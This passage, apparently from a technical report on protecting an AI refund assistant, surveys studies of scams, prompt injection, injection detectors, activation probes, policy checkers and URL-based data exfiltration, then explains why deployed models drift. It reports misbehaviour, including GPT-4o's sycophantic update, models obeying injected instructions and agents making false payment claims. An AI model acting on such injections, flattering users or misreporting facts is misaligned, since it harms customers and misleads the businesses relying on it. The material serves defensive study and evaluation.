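| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 15.6% |

Attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded less often when the attacker added an injection, presumably because the crude command revealed the scam. With the injection, Opus 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate of all the models, so a company that chose by injection results alone would pick it. But without the injection, lies worked on it about twice as often as on GPT-6. This is the most direct evidence so far that testing for injection can't replace testing for semantic attacks.

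A model that resists most attacks may also refuse many legitimate requests, which would drive customers away from a shop assistant. GPT-5.4 refused 45% of legitimate requests from real contacts. Adding a safety prompt cut the success rate of the Chinese scams against it to 0.6%, but raised these refusals to 55%.

Pai and Xian (2026), in *FraudBench*, tested four models as bank agents on 107 fraud scenarios. The agents handled between 49.5% and 64.5% of the attacks safely. Their results break down by type of fraud, with nine scenarios of each type and four models, so 36 attempts per type:

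| Type of attack | Attempts that the agents handled safely |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 27 of 36 |
| False authority, urgency and similar pressure | 27 of 36 |
| Dispute or refund claims that the account records contradict | 16 of 36 |
| Money mule schemes, such as moving money for someone else | 5 of 36 |

Pressure from a supposed authority was no more successful than injection here. The agents struggled much more when they had to compare a customer's story with the records or work out what a series of ordinary transfers added up to. A false claim about a courier's proof of delivery counts as a contradicted claim, a type the agents handled safely less than half the time.

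Pai and Xian describe the results as preliminary. Each scenario ran once, and a small language model graded the transcripts without an automatic check of the bank's database. The agents also received the relevant policy documents directly. When the best of the four models, Gemini 3.6 Flash, had to find the documents itself, its safe rate fell from 64.5% to 51%.

### Why the rates can't be compared directly

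In 2025, CRAFT succeeded against GPT-4o in 2.5% of attempts on shop tasks. In 2026, the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol failed 36% of the attacks in TACT-Bench, which is also set in a shop. This difference doesn't show that models have become less resistant, because CRAFT's shop tasks only check whether the agent skips authentication, while TACT-Bench covers 17 situations and also penalises an agent for refusing legitimate help.

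The studies differ in nearly everything that affects a success rate:

| Study | What counts as a success or failure | What the attacker knows | What one attempt is | Who or what grades it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nakash and colleagues | The agent carries out the forbidden action | The full policy | A conversation of up to 30 turns | A program |
| Zhang | The reply agrees to the request | No hidden information | One message | Two model judges |
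| Kao and colleagues, main test | Private data reaches an outside server | What is normal in a README | One installation | A check of the transfer |
| Hashemi Rad and colleagues | The agent makes a forbidden tool call or leaves the wrong final database | The story, but not the policy | A conversation with repeated tries | A program, with a model for free text |
| He and colleagues | The victim or the agent loses money or credentials | Some of the victim's personal details | A long conversation | A program |
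| Pai and Xian | The agent misses any of the scenario's safety requirements | The facts in the caller's brief | One conversation | A model judge |

An attempt is a single message in one study and a long negotiation in another. The studies also grade results differently, and model judges make mistakes that a database comparison doesn't.

Success rates also depend on the attacker's skill. In CRAFT's airline tests, replacing GPT-4o with the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the attacker cut the success rate against the same agent from 70% to 42.5%. A study by He and colleagues found an even larger gap between scams written by people with advice from anti-fraud specialists and scams written by language models. Against the small model Qwen3-8B, the human-written scams succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 31% for the most successful machine-written set. A low success rate may therefore mean that the agent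 is resistant, or just that the attacks were weak.

Comparisons within one study are more reliable than comparisons across studies because the attacks and the grading stay the same. In TACT-Bench, three models released in 2025 failed on 42% to 48% of the attacks, compared with 28% to 36% for the three models released in 2026. This suggests some progress, although OpenAI is the only developer with a model in both groups. The most useful rate for the kettle shop would come from testing its own assistant, with its own policy and tools, and comparing the result with how often the assistant gives in to a plain forbidden request.

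### From one attempt to twenty

A customer whose false story fails can start a new chat and try again. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, as in the earlier example of a hundred attempts at 1% each. With a 5% chance per attempt and 20 attempts, this gives

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.36 = 0.64.

An attack that fails 95% of the time has about a 64% chance of working at least once in 20 attempts. The chance passes 50% at the fourteenth attempt.

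CRAFT's results show how the independence assumption can fail. The plain forbidden request succeeded in 42.5% of attempts on the airline tasks. If every attempt on every task had the same independent chance of success, at least one of four attempts would succeed on 89% of tasks. The actual figure was 60%. Some tasks were easy to attack, while all four attempts failed on others, so repeating a failed request helped less than the formula predicts.

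As an extreme example, suppose the average success rate is 5% because one false story in twenty always works and the others never do. A customer who repeats one randomly chosen story twenty times still has only a 5% chance of succeeding, while one who tries each story once is certain to succeed. The 64% lies between these two cases. A real attacker can also learn from each refusal, which CRAFT doesn't do from one run to the next.

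Testers can measure this directly by running every scenario several times and keeping the results for each scenario separate. If c of n runs on a scenario succeed, Nakash and colleagues estimate the chance of at least one success in k attempts as

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With one success in four runs, for example, the estimate for two attempts is 1 − 3/6, or 50%. Averaging over all the scenarios gives the rate for an attacker who keeps repeating the same request.

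The shop can also limit the number of attempts. Suppose it passes a customer's refund claim to a member of staff after three refusals, counting refusals across separate chats. An attack with an independent 5% chance of success per attempt would then succeed about 14% of the time, compared with 64% over 20 attempts.

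## How can semantic attacks be detected in live use?

In live use, unlike in a test, nobody knows which customers are lying, and the shop has a few seconds to decide whether to pay. It can run checks at five points: when text arrives, while the model works out what to do, when the model proposes a tool call, when something leaves the system, and after the conversation has ended. The first check can use little besides the text. Later checks can also use the order record, the payment log and anything discovered in the following weeks.

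### Screening the incoming text

The check that takes the least compute is a small classifier that scores each piece of text on how closely it resembles a prompt injection. The application blocks text that scores above a threshold or sends it to a person for review. A higher threshold produces fewer false positives but more missed attacks, so a catch rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

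Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared fifteen of these classifiers on the text that tools return to an agent. Liu used two benchmarks that come with the correct tool calls for each task. τ-bench simulates customer service, and AgentDojo simulates an assistant with access to a bank account, email and similar services. Liu first replayed the correct calls without a language model, so the outputs were certain to be harmless, then planted instructions in the data and replayed the calls again. In τ-bench, the instructions went into product names, which a marketplace seller might control. The catch rates below are for a threshold at which 1% of harmless outputs raise an alarm.

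| Detector | AgentDojo injections caught | τ-bench injections caught | Harmless τ-bench outputs flagged at the default threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 0.0% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 46.2% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 11.0% |

The best detectors are quite good at finding planted instructions, but a company could easily pick a bad one. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in a third benchmark, BIPIA, because its developers had trained it on very similar inputs. It also gave the maximum score of 1.00 to a tool output that only confirmed a password change. Another detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged 30% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs, which would have stopped 69% of the tasks because most tasks need several outputs.

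Customers' messages cause a different kind of false alarm. An honest customer might write "please ignore my previous message, the kettle has turned up", which closely resembles a typical injection. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, tested detectors on harmless prompts of this sort. One detector scored above 0.98 out of 1 on ordinary test data, on a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms. It still flagged about a third of the harmless security-related prompts that the researchers took from public collections. They chose these prompts to be difficult, so a kettle shop would probably see a lower false alarm rate.

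All the attacks in Liu's tests contain an instruction. "My kettle never arrived" doesn't, and it reads the same whether it is true or false, so a classifier that has only the message can't tell which it is. OpenAI made this argument in March 2026 about filters that sort inputs into malicious and regular ones. For these filters, catching a fully developed attack, such as the email with the false authorisation, is "the same very difficult problem as detecting a lie or misinformation", often without the necessary context. OpenAI says the filters don't usually catch such attacks, but gives no figures. The point about context seems the more important one, because a clerk with the courier's records open might catch a lie that nobody could catch from the message alone.

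### Comparing the agent's behaviour with the user's task

A second group of methods checks for signs that the agent has stopped doing what the user asked. In *Get my drift?*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) called this "task drift". Unlike behavioural drift, it happens within a single request, when a document or other outside text diverts the model from the user's task.

Their detector uses the model's activations, the internal numbers that it computes as it processes text. The program records the activations once after the model has read only the user's task, and again after it has read the task together with the outside text. It then subtracts one from the other:

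Δ = Act(task + outside text) − Act(task)

A linear classifier, also called a probe, turns Δ into a score. Abdelnabi and colleagues reported an AUROC above 0.99 on six models. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

That work covered single documents. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that take many steps. The researchers read the activations just before each reply and trained a probe to recognise whether the latest tool result contained an injection. On eight open models, the probes reached 0.934 to 0.979 on attacks, instructions and applications absent from the training data. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers picked each model's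 best layer using the same test data. They also found that a model can obey an injection even when its activations clearly signal one. When they used the probe to trigger a short warning at the start of the model's reasoning, the attack success rate on Qwen3.5-27B fell from 34.6% to zero.

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, showed that a probe's high AUROC can be misleading. In the usual test, injections tend to appear at predictable moments and make the tool output longer. A classifier given only seven numbers about the conversation's position and length, and none of its content, reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98. Kale and Vishwanath then compared each attack with its "clean twin", the same moment in the same task without the injection. At the default threshold, standard probes flagged a median of 80% of the clean twins.

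Adding clean twins and harmless look-alikes to the training data cut this to 17%. With a threshold that flagged 1% of normal tool outputs, the improved probe caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 79% for the standard probe. In applications the probe had not seen in training, it caught 82%, which is perhaps the most useful figure for a company that buys a ready-made detector.

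A company that uses a model hosted by another provider can't read the model's activations, but some detection methods work without them. Dong and colleagues used a small open model to process conversations that other models had produced. A probe on the small model's activations worked about as well as probes on the original models. *DriftNet* (2026) uses only the logged sequence of steps. *AttriGuard* (2026) compares the agent's proposed action with the actions from "shadow" runs to test whether outside text caused it, and allows the action if it matches.

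These methods could catch an instruction in the courier's tracking note to pay a different card, because the customer never asked for that. They don't protect against a dishonest customer. Abdelnabi and colleagues assume that the user's task is trustworthy, and *PlanGuard* (2026), which checks actions against a plan, calls the user's instruction "the absolute root of trust". If a customer lies about a kettle to get a refund and the assistant issues it, there is no drift to detect, and a shadow run would issue the same refund.

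### Checking the tool call against rules and records

The next opportunity comes when the model has proposed a refund but the payment code hasn't yet carried it out. For a missing parcel, the code can look up the order and pay only if

(days since dispatch ≥ 14) and (no proof of delivery) and (sum ≤ $100 or staff approval) and (card = original card).

This code never reads the conversation, so the false claim about the courier's proof of delivery fails on the second condition.

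Most companies have far more rules than this, in documents not written for computers. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) used a language model to turn a written policy into candidate rules and ordinary code to check them for defects. The checking was necessary. The policy said to authenticate the customer before doing anything else, and the model turned this into a rule that would have stopped a shop from serving anyone. The rule blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the tools that do the authenticating.

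Yu and colleagues tested the finished rules on τ²-bench, a newer version of τ-bench, with an open model of 26 billion parameters as the agent. In the shop, the share of state-changing tool calls that broke the policy fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. At the airline, it fell from 66.3% to 2.6%, but the 66.3% depends on a strict reading of the rule that customers must confirm each change. A more lenient reading gives 36.8%. *PolicyGuard* (2026) counts 24 of the 50 airline tasks as calling for a refusal, but the simulated customers aren't skilled attackers, so these results mostly concern ordinary mistakes.

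The rules in NOMOS rely only on tool results and the customer's own messages, never on the model's description of the situation, so an injected note that the customer has agreed to a payment has no effect. Customers' messages are good evidence of what customers want or have agreed to, but not of whether a parcel arrived, so the shop has to make sure that its delivery rule uses the courier's record.

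Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, went further and wrote the policies in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They proved that their checker allows a call only if the formal policy does. Without the checker, five models made at least 33 forbidden calls on τ²-bench, and with it they made none. When the agent received an explanation of each refusal, task success fell only slightly, from 72.7% without the checker to 70.9% with it. A model judge still flagged 6.5% of the guarded conversations, down from 9.7%. The judge makes mistakes, but it also covers rules that the researchers hadn't formalised, and the proof doesn't apply to those.

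The same study shows that a guard can easily become too strict. On a benchmark of injection attacks, LEANGUARD cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the success rate on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. The agent was allowed to read records but not to change anything. A refund assistant with those permissions would be very secure but unable to issue refunds.

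Some rules are hard to write as code, so a company might use a second model to approve each call. In PolicyGuard, a verifier reads the whole dialogue before any state-changing call goes ahead. When Yu and colleagues built their own version, the simulations took 74% longer on average. The larger problem is that the verifier also reads the customer's lies and could be misled by them.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Follow-Up Effect*, measured how models' decisions change when the same message arrives as a follow-up rather than in a new case. They gave models written criteria, a verified fact sheet and a customer's note labelled as unverified. In one case, a home insurer required proof of ownership for a broken stand mixer, and the fact sheet listed none on file. Claude Haiku 5.5 correctly denied the claim, but approved it after the customer replied that a receipt was attached, although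 it wasn't. When the researchers put the identical message in a fresh claim, the model denied it.

Emotional appeals, arguments and insults raised wrong approvals by at most 3.1 percentage points across 130 requests that the criteria clearly ruled out. Invented facts had a much larger effect. All seven model configurations that the researchers compared this way approved requests with an invented fact 14 to 49 points more often when the fact came in reply to a denial than when it came in a fresh request. Telling the models that everything the customer writes is unverified cut approvals of these replies to 5.2% or less for three of the four model families. GPT-6.1-Sol approved none of the requests, but it had also helped to select them.

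A good model with the right instruction can therefore be a useful reviewer. But where a rule depends on a database field, such as proof of delivery, ordinary code can check the field, and the customer's reply can't change the result.

### Checking what leaves the system

Like OWASP, OpenAI advises companies to limit the damage that a successful deception can do. It uses source-sink analysis, an approach from conventional security. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the system, such as a web page that the agent reads. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party. An attacker needs both, so defenders can restrict the sink even when they can't make the source trustworthy.

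The main sink in ChatGPT is a leak of private information, and OpenAI's Safe Url check guards against one way this can happen. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safse when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a URL can carry data to the site's owner. If an attacker gets the agent to open a URL containing the user's email address, the attacker can read that email address in the site's logs, even if nothing shows up in the chat. A list of trusted sites doesn't solve this, because many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere.

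Safe Url instead checks whether the exact address already appears in an index of public web pages, which OpenAI compiles without access to anyone's conversations. An address that was already public is unlikely to contain the user's secrets, so the agent can open it. For any other address, the system either directs the agent to try something else or warns the user. According to an OpenAI help page, ChatGPT always asks for confirmation before opening links to sites that have opted out of the index.

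The check doesn't involve judging whether the attacker's story is true, which is its great advantage over an input filter. But its purpose is narrow. OpenAI says it doesn't guarantee that a page is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions, and neither of OpenAI's two articles reports how many leaks it catches. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* points out that repeated visits to known addresses can still leak a small amount of data. It also lists the risk that some OpenAI developers might not know about the check and release a feature without it.

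Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, turned the source-sink idea into a rule that a program can enforce. Their system, FORGE, records which messages and tool results could have influenced each action. It blocks an action if all three of these conditions hold:

- the action sends something to an outside recipient;
- untrusted text influenced it, directly or through earlier steps;
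- sensitive data influenced it, directly or through earlier steps.

This suits an assistant that summarises documents, because it rarely needs to combine a stranger's text with the company's secrets in an outgoing email. It suits a refund assistant less well, because every refund pays out money in response to a customer's unverified message. A rule that blocked payments influenced by untrusted text would therefore block every refund. The shop also needs the condition that a trusted record supports the payment, which depends on the checks on tool calls.

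The shop's replies are also a sink. In a scenario from *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a refund agent looks up a customer and finds a "critical" risk level and internal notes about past refunds. It must not disclose either. A program can search each outgoing message for the exact text of the notes, but it would miss a paraphrase, such as a polite remark that the customer's earlier refunds had raised concerns.

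### Reviewing conversations afterwards

A review after the conversation comes too late to stop the first payment, but the reviewer has more time and evidence. By then, the courier may have found the parcel, or the customer may have asked for help descaling the kettle they reported lost. The reviewer can also compare conversations, and might notice that one address has reported four lost parcels since spring.

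These detection methods all need good logs. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output and every tool call. Attackers usually have to refine an attack, so a run of failed tool calls may be an early sign of one. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) proposes twelve fields for each event, including the source of the information, an identifier for any approval, and the system's state before and after.

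The same study examined 1,980 recorded τ-bench conversations. The agent changed the database in 88.7% of them, but the customer explicitly gave permission beforehand in only 52.5%. The remaining 36% or so are worth reviewing. Some will be real violations, and in others the customer may have agreed less explicitly.

A reviewer can check some claims with code and others with a model. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) attaches a source to every claim. Code compares exact claims, such as a sum of money, with the stored value. A separate model checks claims that need interpretation, and it receives only the claim and the cited passage, so a persuasive conversation can't affect its verdict. The shop could use code to check "the order left on 3 June" and the model to check "the customer agreed to a replacement".

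The accuracy of such reviews is hard to measure because someone has to know the right answer. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) includes a simple evaluator that compares whether the agent should have changed the database with whether it did. This is easy in a benchmark, where the researchers know what should have happened. A live shop often doesn't know whether it should have paid, and a model judge can't determine this from the transcript either. Model judges also need to be calibrated against human decisions before anyone relies on their scores.

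### The case for detectors as one layer

Input filters can't recognise a lie without evidence, as OpenAI argues, but they can still be useful because many attacks contain more than a lie. In the scam experiments described earlier, attacks on GPT-5.4 were far more successful with an added injection, so a filter that reliably removed the injection would also remove that advantage. Liu's results suggest that the better filters could remove many injections with few false alarms.

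Filters have also improved. *PromptShield* (2025) found that PromptGuard, a popular detector at the time, caught 22.8% of attacks while flagging 2.9% of harmless inputs. Its successor, Prompt Guard 2, caught well over half of the injections in both of Liu's agent benchmarks while flagging 1% of harmless inputs, although the two studies used different attacks.

Companies already use detectors in this limited role. Kale and Vishwanath report that Anthropic runs probes on tool outputs in many of its products. In a typical arrangement, a fast detector checks everything and sends suspicious cases to a slower model, so a false alarm adds about a second of computing instead of losing a customer. At the default threshold, the standard probe sent 315,000 of every million tool outputs for a second check, which would still take about 88 hours at one second each. The improved probe sent 74,000.

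Running several detectors together can catch more attacks, but it can also flag more harmless text. In *WAInjectBench* (2025), a combination of text detectors caught clearly more of the malicious emails and messages in one set of attacks than the best single detector did. However, the combination's false positive rate was almost the sum of the individual rates, because the detectors tended to flag different harmless texts.

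Detectors generally do worse when attackers adapt to them, so Liu treats the measured catch rates as upper bounds. David C warns against relying on blocklists and recommends putting more effort into fixed limits on what the system can do than into keeping malicious text out. This advice still allows for a detector, provided that the shop would be safe enough if the detector missed every attack.

### A thousand false alarms a day

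Suppose a large shop handles 100,000 conversations a day, and 10 of them are attacks. A detector catches 90% of attacks and has a false positive rate of 1%, which sounds impressive. It raises

10 × 0.90 = 9 true alarms

and

99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000 false ones.

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. At three minutes per alarm, staff would need about 50 hours a day to review them all. After a few hundred false alarms, they will probably stop looking carefully.

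The shop can do much better by running the same detector only when the model proposes a refund. Suppose this happens in 2,000 of the 100,000 conversations, and all 10 attackers are seeking a refund.

| | Every conversation | Proposed refunds only |
|---|---|---|
| Cases checked | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Attacks among them | 10 | 10 |
| True alarms | 9 | 9 |
| False alarms | about 1,000 | about 20 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.9% | 31% |
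| Staff time at three minutes each | 50 hours | 1.5 hours |

The improvement comes from excluding 98,000 conversations in which no money was about to be paid out, while the detector's accuracy stays the same. This also excludes attacks that the assistant has already refused, so in practice there may be fewer than 10 left to catch.

The second column may understate the false alarms, because honest refund requests resemble dishonest ones more than questions about opening hours do. If the false positive rate among refund requests were 5%, there would be about 100 false alarms and only 8% of the alarms would be real. The shop would also miss any attacker who wanted something other than a refund, such as another customer's address, and would need a separate check for those attacks.

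A better detector could achieve the same without narrowing the search, but for half of its alarms to be real across all 100,000 conversations, its false positive rate would have to be about 0.009%, or one false alarm per 11,000 harmless conversations. By the rule of three, demonstrating this rate would take about 33,000 harmless conversations without a single false alarm. Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the 1,533 harmless outputs in Liu's τ-bench data, but that result is still compatible with a true rate of 0.2%, or 200 false alarms per 100,000 outputs. *PVDetector* (2026), a detector for agents with a single purpose, sets its threshold for a 1% false positive rate on just 100 harmless queries, and even zero false alarms in a sample that size would be compatible with a true rate of 3%.

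### Which false claims can the shop check?

For the refund assistant, much depends on whether a record exists that the customer didn't write.

| Customer's claim | Record that bears on it | What the record can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| "You sent it three weeks ago." | Dispatch date | Nothing |
| "Your colleague already approved this." | Log of staff approvals | Whether someone approved it and forgot to log it |
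| "I've attached the receipt." | The attachment, or its absence | Whether the receipt is genuine |
| "My last refund was never paid." | Payment log | Whether the bank credited it |
| "The driver admitted scanning the wrong parcel." | Courier's proof of delivery | Whether the driver said so, until the courier answers |
| "It arrived broken", with a photograph | Order record | Whether the photograph is genuine |
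| "It never came", without proof of delivery | Tracking history | Whether the parcel arrived |

For most of the first five claims, the shop can have ordinary code look up the record whenever a customer makes the claim, and act on the record rather than the customer's statement. It shouldn't rely on the model to remember to check. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) describes a simulated market in which agents made 137 false claims about payments, all of which could have been checked against a bank ledger. In 73% of these cases, the agent had read the ledger within the simulated day before it made the claim. The agents also made 70 false claims about handing over products, which no tool could check.

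Photographs used to be reasonable evidence of damage, but generative AI has made them easy to fake. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce*, interviewed 29 merchants and platform workers about invented defects such as mould on food or cracks in a screen. Merchants had started to ask for videos from several angles, but customers often refused, and proving a fraud could cost more than the product was worth. Merchants could ask for the product back before giving a refund, which would show whether it was damaged, but this would add postage costs and annoy some customers.

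The shop can't ask a customer to return a parcel that never arrived, but the customer's history provides limited evidence about whether the claim is honest. If couriers lose 1% of parcels at random, an honest customer with five orders has about a one in 100,000 chance of losing at least three. Three such claims are therefore suspicious, but a shop with a million customers who have each placed five orders will have about ten honest customers who lost that many, and more if some live in buildings where parcels get stolen. A member of staff should therefore look at the account before the shop refuses the refund.

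## Why does a deployed application's behaviour change?

In March, the refund assistant from an earlier example asked for a photograph of every broken item. By June, it was paying a third of claims for broken items without one. Nobody at the shop had edited the system prompt, but the assistant's replies also depend on many other things, and the shop controls only some of them.

| Who makes the change | What can change | How the assistant might stop asking for photographs |
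|---|---|---|
| The model's provider | The model, or the hardware and software that run it | A new version treats a detailed description as good enough |
| The shop's developers and staff | System prompt, settings, tools, documents and handling of memory | A note on the policy page lets colleagues waive the photograph for regular customers |
| Customers | The kinds of request | More customers report missing parts, which are hard to photograph |
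| The application | Conversation history and stored notes | The assistant saves "no photograph needed" after one exception and reads the note again next time |
| An attacker | Documents or stored notes, a little at a time | Dozens of planted entries describe refunds without photographs as normal |

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

A provider can replace a model without changing its name. In 2023, users complained that GPT-4 had become worse at things it used to do well. OpenAI denied this, and TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* quotes an OpenAI vice-president who suspected that people notice more problems when they use a model more heavily.

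In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, all of which OpenAI still offered to developers. They asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime and told them to reason step by step. Between the two versions, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and its average reply shrank from 821 characters to about four. The accuracy of the older GPT-3.5 rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

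All 500 numbers were prime, however, so a model could score 100% by always answering yes. In Normal Tech's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) argued that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that nothing in the study showed a loss of ability. They tested the same models on 500 composite numbers, which are products of smaller numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered that the number was prime, while the June version almost always answered that it was composite. The March version wrote out long lists of divisors to try but usually gave its answer without doing the divisions.

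For the final version of their paper, Chen and colleagues used 1,000 primes and composites, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. If half of these numbers were prime and the scores on primes stayed the same, the scores on composites must have been

March: 2 × 84.0 − 97.6 = 70.4%

June: 2 × 51.1 − 2.4 = 99.8%.

The June scores fit a model that nearly always answers "composite". The March scores are harder to explain, because a model that nearly always answered "prime" would get only about half of the 1,000 numbers right. The choice of composites may account for this, since Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30, and therefore all the easy cases, such as even numbers. Their objection explains most of the collapse in scores in the first version of the paper, but perhaps not the whole fall in the second.

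The programming results show more clearly the difference between a model's ability and its behaviour. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran and passed their tests fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around the code even though the prompt asked for code only. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the June version scored 70%. A product that ran the model's output directly would have failed far more often after the update, even though the model had become better at programming.

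Formatting can also make a model look better than its predecessor. In a question-answering agent built with the LangChain framework, GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. In one example, the March version had found the right answer, but the agent's code rejected it because of its format.

The researchers also ran each version twice on an opinion survey to check how much of the change was random. GPT-3.5 changed 2.8% of its answers between the two March runs and 7.0% between the two June runs, but 27% between March and June. An average score can change little even when many individual answers change. On a medical exam, GPT-4's score fell by only about four percentage points, but 12.2% of its answers were different because the June version corrected some old mistakes and made new ones. Similarly, a shop could see the same refund rate in both months even though different customers got refunds.

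These models are long out of date, but the practical problem remains. Normal Tech points out that it is little comfort to developers that a model still has an ability if their old prompts no longer elicit it. Developers could avoid surprise updates by choosing a dated version, but at the time OpenAI kept each one for only a few months. Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 had become less capable, but asked how anyone could build dependable software on a platform that changed without proper release notes.

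### A GPT-4o update that passed its tests

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within about a year, all under the same name, and finished rolling out the last of these on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

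OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Reward signals score the model's replies during training, which makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. The ratings probably increased sycophancy further, since people sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them.

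Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of prompts (offline evaluations), and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users got the new version and OpenAI compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided to trust the users' reaction and release the update.

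The A/B test could hardly have been an independent check, because it counted thumbs-up ratings, which the training had just rewarded the model for earning. If users like flattery, a more flattering model scores better in both the training and the test. Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was to trust the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers' impressions.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as hoped. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the effects, then began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI hadn't announced the update beforehand because it expected the change to be subtle.

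A shop could make a similar mistake on a smaller scale. If its developers pick the highest-rated conversations as examples for the assistant, most will be ones in which customers got their refunds. The assistant might then grant refunds more readily, and its ratings would rise.

### Habits that no test looked for

Some changes build up so gradually that no single release looks wrong. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI explains in *Where the goblins came from* (2026) that the habit developed gradually, without the failed evaluation or sudden jump in a training metric that usually reveals a bug.

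ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins came from a reward signal for its optional "Nerdy" personality, which accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that this personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. A Nerdy response therefore contained, on average, about 78 times as many goblin mentions as any other response. Further training spread the habit to the rest of ChatGPT, so users who had never chosen the personality saw it too.

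A correction can also go too far. In September 2026, some users complained that ChatGPT began nearly every reply with their name. After the release of GPT-6.2 in late November, one user found that ChatGPT hadn't used their name in six conversations. *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name* (Keverenge, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Justin Bleuel, who said the company had asked the previous model to use names less often and had overcorrected. OpenAI began rolling out a fix in December.

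Other reports are much harder to judge. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has suddenly started dropping a lot more f-bombs lately* describes unprompted swearing in August 2026 and cites colleagues and two Reddit threads as support. But the journalist had already written "God damn" in the conversation, and a few anecdotes can't show whether ChatGPT swore more often than in July.

### Faults in running the model

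A provider can change an application's behaviour without retraining the model, for example by storing the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, with fewer digits. This saves memory and computing time, but the rounding slightly changes the probability of each possible next word. If two words were almost equally likely, the model may switch from one to the other.

Faults in the hardware and software that run a model can have larger effects. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping faults in August and September 2025. One initially sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic made the problem worse, and two days later the fault affected 16% of requests in the worst hour.

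A follow-up message usually went to the same server as the message before it, so users had very different experiences. In the shop, one customer might get a series of poor replies while the assistant worked normally for everyone else.

Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. The third fault came from a shortcut for finding the most probable next tokens, the small pieces of text that a model generates one at a time. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending on unrelated details such as which operations the computer had just run, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

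Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where problems had occurred. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the traffic change, which had seemed routine.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Developers can alter a product as much as the provider of its model can. Anthropic is both the developer and the model provider for Claude Code, its programming agent. In March and April 2026, many users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product. The model's weights stayed the same, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* notes, and developers who used the models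 directly through Anthropic's API weren't affected.

| In effect, 2026 | Change | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Lower default reasoning effort, from high to medium | Shorter waits | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
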